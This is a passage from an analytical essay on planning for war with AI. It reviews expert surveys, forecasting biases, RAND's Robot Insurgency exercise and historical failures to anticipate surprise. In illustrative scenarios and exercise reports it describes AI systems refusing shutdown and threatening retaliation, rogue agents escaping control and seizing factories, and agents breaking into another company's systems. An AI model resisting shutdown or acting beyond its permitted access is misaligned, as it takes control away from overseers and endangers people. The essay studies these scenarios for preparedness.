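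Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could stay calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. The product is the expert's weight, but an expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, set the weights using some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted panels did better than a simple average of the experts in 26 of 33 studies.

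Suitable test questions are hard to find for a war with AI. Organisers could ask how long engineers took to restore power after certain blackouts or how long particular ceasefires lasted, or they could use near-term forecasts about AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in spring 2026 how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey began, and organisers can check that forecast once the year ends. Such questions would reveal which experts are overconfident, but they would not test anyone's judgement of whether an AI system facing deletion would fight, and the scenario may depend most on that judgement.

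### RAND's panel of 24

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used the Delphi method to assess policies rather than scenarios. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States judged whether each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures would be a desirable and feasible way to make AI developers reduce the chance of catastrophe, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

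The experts rated most categories as uncertain on both counts, and by the last round they were more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them than at the start. They gave their highest ratings to voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and their lowest to mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

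The experts may have grown more sceptical because they learned about obstacles from one another, or because the gloomier answers in each summary influenced the others. The panel also consisted of 24 Americans judging only one country's politics in early 2025. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, a direct federal restriction though far from a comprehensive policy.

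Another group of experts seems much more optimistic. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), at least 91 per cent of those surveyed judged each proposed measure technically feasible. The two results are compatible, because engineers may be able to carry out an audit that no legislature will require. People planning for war should therefore ask engineers whether inspectors could detect secret training, and ask political scientists and diplomats whether rival governments would let the inspectors in.

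### What the surveys found

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, tried to find out which AI disasters specialists considered most likely. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then divided the probability among five explanations and a category for anything else:

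- a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world;
- many AI systems learn to seek influence, and people lose everything when those systems fail;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose influence over the future;
- humans fight a war that developments in AI made possible or worse;
- people deliberately misuse AI.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 per cent. Individual respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, and 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 per cent or less. Respondents also rated their own confidence on a scale from 0 to 6, and the median rating was 2.

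These answers predate ChatGPT, and 69 per cent of the respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the scenario with a single hostile system since entering the field. The wording was also unclear. One reader pointed out that the definition seemed to cover a nuclear war that a safe AGI would have prevented if it had been built in time. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so, and they advised readers to treat the results with caution.

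More recent figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So a planner who picked one expert at random and questioned them at length would still face a wide range of possibilities.

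In May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about catastrophe for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The most severe case was an AI catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
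| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk. That fits the later dates, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts put it at 62 per cent, superforecasters at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors in infrastructure systems and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

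A far larger Delphi study produced numbers that are hard to reconcile with these. Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to a summary of the study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if present trends continue. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave their smaller event no more than a one-in-four chance by 2031.

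Part of the gap comes from definitions. Saeri and colleagues' definition covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, and the last is easy to imagine and hard to rule out. The risks also overlap, since one cyberattack could fall under several headings. But it is quite possible that people who assess 24 dangers one at a time give each a higher probability than they would if they had to arrive at a plausible total.

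#### Did anyone ask about war with AI?

None of these published results gives a probability for a severe human-AI conflict. The war scenario in the 2020 survey was about war between humans. Two other scenarios, about hostile or influence-seeking AI, could include fighting, but respondents were assuming that humanity had already lost, so the survey did not cover a war that ended in a truce or a human victory. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of a tenth of humanity would exclude a war that killed 50 million people. Its smaller event would include that war, but also a software fault that killed 50 people.

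The Institute for Security and Technology came nearest. A third of its respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and 40 per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. Neither answer reveals whether they pictured AI systems fighting an army, a terrorist with an AI assistant or something else. (Misuse by adversaries was the threat they ranked highest.)

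Some experts dislike questions of this kind. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he regretted taking part in an earlier survey because the organisers asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led that survey, replied that it was still important to know whether most AI researchers considered such risks a concern. Both have a point, but van Erven's objection matters more to a planner. An official who learns that experts put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent still doesn't know whether to train negotiators or protect power stations.

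### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Detail in a scenario distorts experts' estimates of its probability, in addition to any good-story bias in the choice of plot. This is a problem for the obvious reply to van Erven, which is to give experts a full story and ask how probable it is.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda as 31, outspoken, very bright and concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, and adding a condition can never raise a probability. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

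Professional forecasters can also judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and the analysts rated that scenario more than three times as likely, although it was only one of the ways a break could happen.

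A war scenario contains many more steps than that. Here is one with five, each of which has a probability of 0.7 if all the earlier ones have happened:

1. A company builds an AI system of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with its owner's.
2. The system learns that the company plans to delete it.
3. It refuses to shut down and threatens to retaliate.
4. The government uses force against it.
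5. The AI side keeps fighting for months and kills thousands of people.

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If a story leads to war in five steps, each with a probability of 0.7 given the steps before it, the probability of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Readers may still come to think the war is likely, because each step seems likely once they have accepted the one before.

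This arithmetic can also make war look less likely than it is. The 17 per cent applies to one route, and a war could start in other ways, such as through the sabotage by scattered agents described earlier. Small changes to the probability of each step also change the result a lot. With 0.8 at every step it would be 33 per cent, and with 0.6 it would be 8 per cent. Someone who invents enough steps and lowers the probability of each one slightly can make almost anything look very unlikely, so the calculation is better for catching overconfidence in a story than for estimating the chance of war.

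Tversky and Kahneman found that people committed the conjunction fallacy less often when they estimated counts instead of percentages. In a question about heart attacks among men in a health survey, 65 per cent of people committed it when they estimated percentages, but only 25 per cent did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. Counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. There are no past wars with AI to count, but an organiser could ask experts to picture 100 possible futures and say how many contain each event.

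The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem in scenario exercises. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had experts work through detailed scenarios of the future of Japan and of Canada, including ways in which Quebec might leave. As they split the possibilities into more specific stories, they gave many of them too much probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts Tetlock called foxes, who were usually the better forecasters, because they could see how each story might come true. Quebec is still part of Canada, so any increase in the probability they gave to its leaving made their forecasts less accurate.

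### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Tetlock's result counts against using scenarios to estimate probabilities. But planners mostly use them to make decisions, and the experiments on that use are more encouraging.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, tested whether the method reduces framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For instance, patients may accept an operation that 90 per cent survive but refuse one that kills 10 per cent. In the experiment, management students who used scenario planning were less affected by the wording of a business problem. The researchers also found that decision quality improved.

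Students solving a business case are in a very different position from a cabinet in a crisis. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports field experiments with working professionals. Working through several scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall, but it did lead them to choose more flexible investments. Each scenario also made them favour whatever would be useful in it. This should worry planners a little, because whoever picks the scenarios can influence the decision without arguing for it. For example, a ministry that sees only scenarios of sudden attack will probably buy weapons rather than train negotiators.

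These experiments are compatible with Tetlock's. People who work through a scenario may notice that their plan fails in it and make a better one, but also come to overestimate how likely the scenario is. An organiser can limit this overestimation by collecting probabilities before anyone reads the scenarios, requiring the probabilities of competing outcomes to add up to 1, and excluding the people who wrote the scenarios from the forecasting. The evidence on decisions is still limited, because neither experiment dealt with war or could show whether the participants' choices would have turned out well.

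### RAND's advice on combining the two

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of AGI's arrival, not of war. They say their review is not systematic, and they support their advice with experience from defence planning rather than experiments. Their advice still fits the experimental results fairly well, because they recommend using forecasts and scenarios for different purposes.

They would use forecasts to decide which scenarios deserve attention, without trying to settle the exact probability of each. They consider the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates a fairly robust signal, but any specific date a weak one. A government could reasonably conclude from this that it needs some scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years, but not that the war in one of them would start in 2029. Planners should also choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for,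 rather than settle on the most comfortable future.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, which connect a forecast to a choice. For example, an official could ask how much less likely the six-week war would be if inspectors could verify that training had stopped. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for slow and rapid progress are also conditional, but they depend on the state of technology, which no single minister controls.

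Where experts still disagree, the review advises finding out whether they differ about facts, about how the world works or about values. Suppose two advisers put the probability of the six-week war at 5 and 30 per cent. If they disagree about how quickly the successor system will improve, new test results might bring them together. If one thinks an AI system facing deletion would always fight and the other thinks it would usually give in, they disagree about how the world works, and test results won't help much. Averaging their estimates to 17.5 per cent would give the minister a figure that neither adviser believes and hide why they disagree.

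Finally, governments should decide in advance which developments, often called signposts, would make them reconsider their assumptions. The review suggests two for anyone planning on a slow arrival of AGI: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI systems doing more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues don't want such events to trigger an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and become too good for tests that researchers meant to last for years, and none of those milestones alone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could have specified beforehand.

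## What have exercises about rogue AI shown?

In a tabletop exercise, an organiser tells a dozen people that a catastrophe has already begun and asks what they would do next, rather than how likely it is, as in a survey of experts. Several organisations have run such exercises about advanced AI, but the opponent is usually a foreign government or a criminal group. RAND's Robot Insurgency is the best-documented exercise in which AI systems are the opponent.

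### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that RAND held over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had different participants, who did not need to prepare. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and imaginary staff supplied possible courses of action.

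The scenario begins in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

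The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want. The players recommend new steps and review their earlier advice. In some runs, they also considered what could have prevented the crisis.

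| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the 17 people with government experience were in the last run, and the third run had one government staff member and 11 analysts. RAND had picked the analysts for their knowledge of AI and AI policy, so the results are better evidence of what specialists would advise than of what a cabinet would do. The exercise was also part of a series called "Day After AGI", which gave participants a reason to suspect AI from the start that officials in a real crisis would lack.

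### Confronting China or asking for its help

The players' advice after the first attack depended mainly on whom they blamed. In every run they discussed whether China was behind it. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

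They couldn't prepare for both possibilities at once. A government that rushes forces towards Taiwan will struggle to persuade Beijing to work closely with it on computer security. But if it asks for that cooperation and China is the attacker, it loses time and may reveal what its investigators know.

To see why the players wanted investigators to identify attackers faster, suppose the president's advisers estimate the total harm from each choice in arbitrary units.

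| Response | If China attacked | If AI agents attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 60 | 20 |
| Wait a week for investigators | 40 | 40 |

If the advisers think there is a 60 per cent chance that China is responsible, confronting it has an expected loss of 52 (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100). The expected loss is 44 for cooperating and 40 for waiting, so they should wait. If investigators could reach an answer within a day, the loss from waiting might be only 25, and waiting would be the best choice whenever the probability that China was responsible lay between about 13 and 94 per cent. But if further attacks raised the loss from waiting to 50, at least one of the other two options would always look better, and the president would have to act without knowing who was responsible.

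In all four runs, the players worried that more attacks were coming. They said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps also make waiting less harmful, although isolating the wrong data centre could still cut off a hospital.

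The exercise settles the question of blame after a week because RAND wrote the answer into the second turn. A real investigation could take longer or reach the wrong conclusion. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That took about as long as in the exercise, but OpenAI made the discovery itself, using its own records. Smith and colleagues' players had already pointed out that the government would depend on information from the owners and operators of the affected networks.

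Nobody in Robot Insurgency played China, so the exercise cannot show whether Beijing would have helped. China's leaders would also have to work out who was behind the attacks. With similar attacks happening worldwide, they might suspect that Washington had released the agents and was now asking for access to Chinese networks. In every run, the players wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the confusion. A government could prepare both in peacetime, but during a crisis it would have to convince Beijing that the deterrent measures were not the start of an attack.

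### Shutting systems down

In all four runs, the players wanted to disconnect machines that the attacker might control, but many doubted that the government could. They didn't know which robots, vehicles and control systems were in use across the country or which of those were vulnerable. To decide which essential services to protect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The list covers whole sectors, such as electricity and water, but the players wanted to know which installations were most at risk and how to take them offline safely.

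Private companies build and run most of these machines, and some are abroad, so an American official might need a foreign manufacturer's help to disable a delivery robot in Chicago. Some players suggested building physical off-switches into machines, because an attacker who controls a machine's software could ignore an order sent through it. In two runs, players who discussed such switches also worried about security and civil rights. A later government could abuse a switch that stops every car in a city, and so could an attacker who learned how to use it.

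The players also wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy and ordinary people, but nobody could tell them. A cabinet that shuts down a power plant to keep an attacker from controlling it still causes a blackout, so it needs some estimate of the harm before deciding that the shutdown would do less damage than the attack.

Two of the players' other requests could also conflict with a shutdown. One group noticed that the agents had probably compromised much of the telephone and internet system, so officials would need another way to tell companies what to disconnect. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI. They wanted a plan to keep developing defensive systems during the crisis, but those systems would need some of the data centres that other measures might take offline.

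Players in two runs discussed whether to ask citizens to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover. The groups agreed only that the government would need to tell people something.

### The missing response plan

The players wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines, whoever was behind the attack. They said that the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities for it. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and rules of engagement (when and how forces may use violence) for an opponent that existed mainly in computer networks.

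This testimony is useful but not conclusive, because an office that none of the players had worked in might hold a plan they did not know about. Even then, their ignorance would matter if the people they represented would also be unaware of the plan in a real crisis. An official can check both possibilities by asking the relevant departments for the plan and the name of the person who would carry it out.

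SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) cites a report by Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies safety practices at AI developers. The report found that few leading laboratories had published plans for shutting down a model that resisted human control. Some may have private plans, but a government can't rehearse a plan it has never seen, even if it would need the company's cooperation in the first hour.

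### An opponent that does not communicate

After the second turn began, the players had to guess the agents' goals. The agents had killed people and were taking over factories, but they had made no demands. Players asked to better understand an AI agent's motives and how to communicate with it. They also wanted a way to tell whether an attack was deliberate or an accident.

The players had no evidence to show which guess was right, and each guess leads to a different policy. If the agents took the factories to defend themselves against deletion, an offer to leave some of them running might stop the attacks. If they were carrying out a badly written instruction, an offer might have no effect, and engineers would do better to look for the instruction. If they were preparing for a larger attack, a pause for talks would help them prepare.

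Under Fearon's bargaining model, even a hostile opponent would usually have a reason to reveal what it wanted, because it could then receive concessions without the losses of fighting. People can therefore infer something from an opponent's silence, but only a little. An AI side might stay silent because it wants nothing people could offer, because talking would reveal its location, or because it has no leadership that could make a promise. In RAND's exercise, the AI agents were silent simply because the designers wrote no messages for them.

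In every run, the players looked for ways to attack the agents, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. Smith and colleagues do not describe any group making the agents an offer. Attacking is a natural reaction to an opponent that has killed 26 people and will not talk, but it leaves negotiation untested. The exercise also ends before any ceasefire, so players never had to decide what the agents could keep or who would check that they had stopped.

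Robot Insurgency might not count as a severe human-AI conflict. The attacks are violent and widespread, but the players see only the first week and don't know whether the agents have goals of their own. If a malfunction caused the attacks, they would be a very large accident rather than a conflict.

### Exercises with other opponents

Robot Insurgency belongs to RAND's Infinite Potential series, in which players work through crises caused by advanced AI. RAND's Richard Girven wrote in autumn 2025 that his team had run the exercises 52 times with nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 people per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

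Most of the published exercises are about something other than rogue AI. In *Two Moonshots*, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims that it has already succeeded. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which people misuse AI models to create biological threats and an accidental release causes a pandemic. In the Societal Warfare games, covered in another of RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports, the opponent is China, which exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and then attacks AI facilities.

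Across these four scenarios RAND held 27 runs, and AI was the opponent in four.

A separate RAND report combines the results of 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Its five scenarios don't include Robot Insurgency. Two concern energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and the others are called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. The report's summary mentions a possible collapse of technical control but doesn't identify the opponent in any scenario, so a planner can't tell from it how many of the 26 games involved a rogue AI.

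*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded, to carry out cyberattacks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost its influence over the attackers' tools.

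The European officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary security problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance. Robot Insurgency's players didn't have that argument because their exercise began with 26 deaths. A real conflict with AI might begin more like the European exercise, with a rise in break-ins that each look routine.

Exercises outside RAND give AI other roles. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran one with members of Congress. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the members played the U.S. government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 recorded Chinese cyber operations. The agent made the opponent's moves, but it was acting on behalf of a state.

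Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and companies that compete to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were fragile, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. The AI systems that teams build can cause a catastrophe, but they are not an independent side with its own strategy.

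The AI Futures Project's exercises come closer to a contest with AI, because one participant plays the AI systems and can lie, bargain, wait and respond to the other players. The team used these exercises as material for *AI 2027*, so its story does not independently confirm their outcomes.

| Exercise | Who is the opponent? | Who decides what the AI systems do? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Rogue AI agents | The designers, in advance |
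| Two Moonshots | A rival state | The designers, in advance |
| Viral Uplift | People who misuse AI | The designers, in advance |
| Societal Warfare | China | The designers, in advance |
| European exercises | Criminals who misuse AI | The designers, in advance |
| Red Kraken | China | An AI agent plays China |
| Intelligence Rising | Rival governments and companies | Facilitators and the rules |
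| AI Futures Project | Other players, including the AI side | A participant |

Some findings recur in exercises with different opponents. The players in Societal Warfare also struggled to establish who was attacking them in time to respond, and the European officials depended on whatever a developer chose to tell them. This suggests that slow attribution and poor access to information are general weaknesses in how governments handle AI crises, so fixing them would be worthwhile even if no AI system ever turned against people. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the exercises were less alike. RAND helped design all of them, and they all used the same two-turn format and asked players what they would need.

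### What AI companies are preparing for

AI companies also run exercises, mostly in private. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October), Curi (2026) reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through scenarios of a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. The executives think the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might start when a swarm of agents escapes from a company's internal tests, or when someone finds a harmful use for a model already on sale. AI would be the opponent only if agents escaped.

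An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams discuss a range of possible scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry, whose names and number were not given, told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. The exercise was about the aftermath of a disaster, so it is not evidence of when one might happen.

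Curi's report is almost entirely about planning for the backlash after a disaster, which covers what executives would tell Congress and which laws they would support. It says little about planning for the harm itself, which would specify who can stop the agents, how the company would warn hospitals and power companies, and which records it would give to investigators. The planning concentrates on educating members of Congress, because executives see no chance of regulation passing now but want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November 2026 elections and try to shut AI down quickly. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because the economy depends on AI construction and anyone can already download many capable models.

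None of this proves that the companies neglect the harm. OpenAI's description of its exercises is broad enough to include it, and a company has good reasons to keep its technical plans secret. Other outlets that picked up the story described no other exercises that might show whether they do.

The two kinds of planning can also conflict. In the first hours after a blackout, investigators would want all of a company's records, including any sign that its staff had ignored a warning. The people preparing for congressional hearings might prefer to release less, and later. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercise faced a mild version of this conflict when they had to rely on a developer's own account of its model. They suggested using public funding and government contracts to get more information from developers. A company could test its arrangements by putting its engineers and lobbyists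 in the same exercise and asking who decides what to tell the government in the first hour.

### What a game can establish

A single run of an exercise can reveal a gap. If a former cabinet member cannot say who may order a manufacturer to disable its robots, someone should find out whether anyone has that authority. Robot Insurgency produced several such questions, and officials can answer them without agreeing on how likely a rogue AI is. Girven describes the purpose of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", and the results fit it well.

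Repeating the exercise would not help estimate how likely loss of control is, because the agents escape in every run of the scenario. RAND chose the scenario because many people describe loss of control as a potentially enormous risk, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what form it would take.

Many players thought that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. RAND's designers had decided how far the agents would spread, so the exercise isn't evidence of how far real agents would get. The players would probably have been more hopeful if the script had confined the agents to three data centres.

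The exercise also can't show which response works. The designers wrote the second turn before anyone played, so the agents spread around the world whether the players had isolated data centres or sent ships towards Taiwan. To learn whether isolation helps, designers would have to let players' decisions affect what happens next. This would require a rule for how much isolation slows the agents, and the result would depend on that rule.

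Even findings about the players themselves rest on a small sample. If only half of all possible groups of American officials would seek China's help against a rogue AI, four randomly chosen groups would still all do so about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). RAND's groups were not a random sample, and the scenario and suggested responses changed slightly between runs. The unanimous results are therefore a reason to investigate the problem, but a poor basis for predicting what the next administration would do.

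RAND's analysts searched their notes for capabilities and plans that the players wanted, so they were almost certain to end up with a list of missing capabilities. Because the players didn't have to pay for anything on the list, they could ask for faster attribution, backup systems and secure communications without saying which mattered most. A fixed budget would force each group to choose and make the groups' choices easier to compare.

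Smith and colleagues plan to let some future groups identify the attacker quickly, or play a version of the scenario with better-protected infrastructure. If RAND assigns groups to each version at random and keeps everything else the same, this could show whether faster attribution changes what players recommend, but not whether their recommendations are wise.

Replacing the script with a live opponent would make the exercise less predictable. A human player might think of a deception that the designers had missed, as could happen in the AI Futures Project's exercises. But the player would have human motives, and might attack early only because the session was about to end. An AI agent like CSIS's could play the part instead. CSIS could train its agent on a long record of Chinese operations, but no comparable record of rogue AI exists, so a model playing a rogue AI would probably draw heavily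 on films, novels and essays about AI takeover.

Real incidents are beginning to give exercise designers better material. Designers can now study how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face, and build some of that behaviour into the agents in their next exercise. But OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a system would do if it were trying to survive a government's attempt to destroy it.

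## How do scenarios become too narrow, and what widens them?

Exercise designers, like anyone who plans for a crisis, can only include dangers they have thought of. Governments have several times prepared carefully for one disaster and then suffered another they had dismissed or never considered.

### Preparing for the wrong surprise

In late 1941, American officials expected Japan to attack somewhere, most likely in Southeast Asia. Japan bombed the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Roberta Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, studied the failure in a 1962 book. In the foreword, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Thomas Schelling wrote that few governments had ever been more alert, but that officials were so busy thinking about the obvious Japanese moves that they did not hedge against the one Japan made.

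Schelling blamed the failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor on a habit of confusing "the unfamiliar with the improbable". Planners find a danger strange because nobody has studied it, assume that strange things are unlikely, and so see no reason to study it. Schelling also pointed out that a good deterrent can make a good target. Japan would have called off the attack if there had been no fleet in Hawaii to destroy.

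Before the September 2001 attacks, officials had thought of suicide hijackings but did not prepare for them. In *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its final report, the 9/11 Commission describes a 1999 paper in which Federal Aviation Administration analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things al Qaeda might try. The analysts judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea because they thought it was unrealistic and would distract from their main subject, a war in Korea.

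Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in 1998 about terrorists flying a small jet full of explosives towards Washington. Pentagon officials told him they could send up fighters but would need the president to say when they could shoot, and there was no procedure for asking him. The exercise did not settle the problem. Clarke later said his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings.

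According to the 9/11 Commission, the intelligence agencies spent decades after Pearl Harbor developing a method for avoiding surprise attacks. Analysts were supposed to imagine how an enemy might attack, identify the likely warning signs, watch for them and prepare defences. Nobody applied this method to hijacked aircraft. In late August 2001 the CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it changed nothing because nobody had decided in advance that flying lessons were a warning sign. The commissioners admitted that hindsight makes such clues look clearer than they were. Clarke told them that there had been tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands.

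After 2001 terrorism became the familiar danger, and 12 of the 15 American national planning scenarios concerned it.

Before Covid-19, Britain's planners had scenarios for a huge epidemic and a small one, but none for a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the government's risk assessments assumed that pandemic influenza would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, while a new infectious disease would cause 2,000 casualties and kill 200. Officials had based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which was also caused by a coronavirus but never became a pandemic.

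The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that a larger coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable after SARS and a related disease, MERS. It therefore rejected several witnesses' description of COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. It also found that planners had mostly asked how to cope with mass illness, not how to prevent it.

Katharine Hammond, who had run the office responsible for the risk assessments, told the inquiry that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to write several scenarios for each kind of pandemic. Anyone who wants more scenarios has to answer this objection, because each new one takes time officials could spend preparing for the others.

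### The usual story of a war with AI

In the most familiar story, a single AI system suddenly turns on everyone. It is openly hostile, humanity unites against it, and the two sides fight until one has lost everything. Specialists usually avoid some of these assumptions. For example, the AI systems in *AI 2027* hide their intentions, and RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise has many separate agents. But each assumption is easy to adopt without noticing, and each has a plausible alternative.

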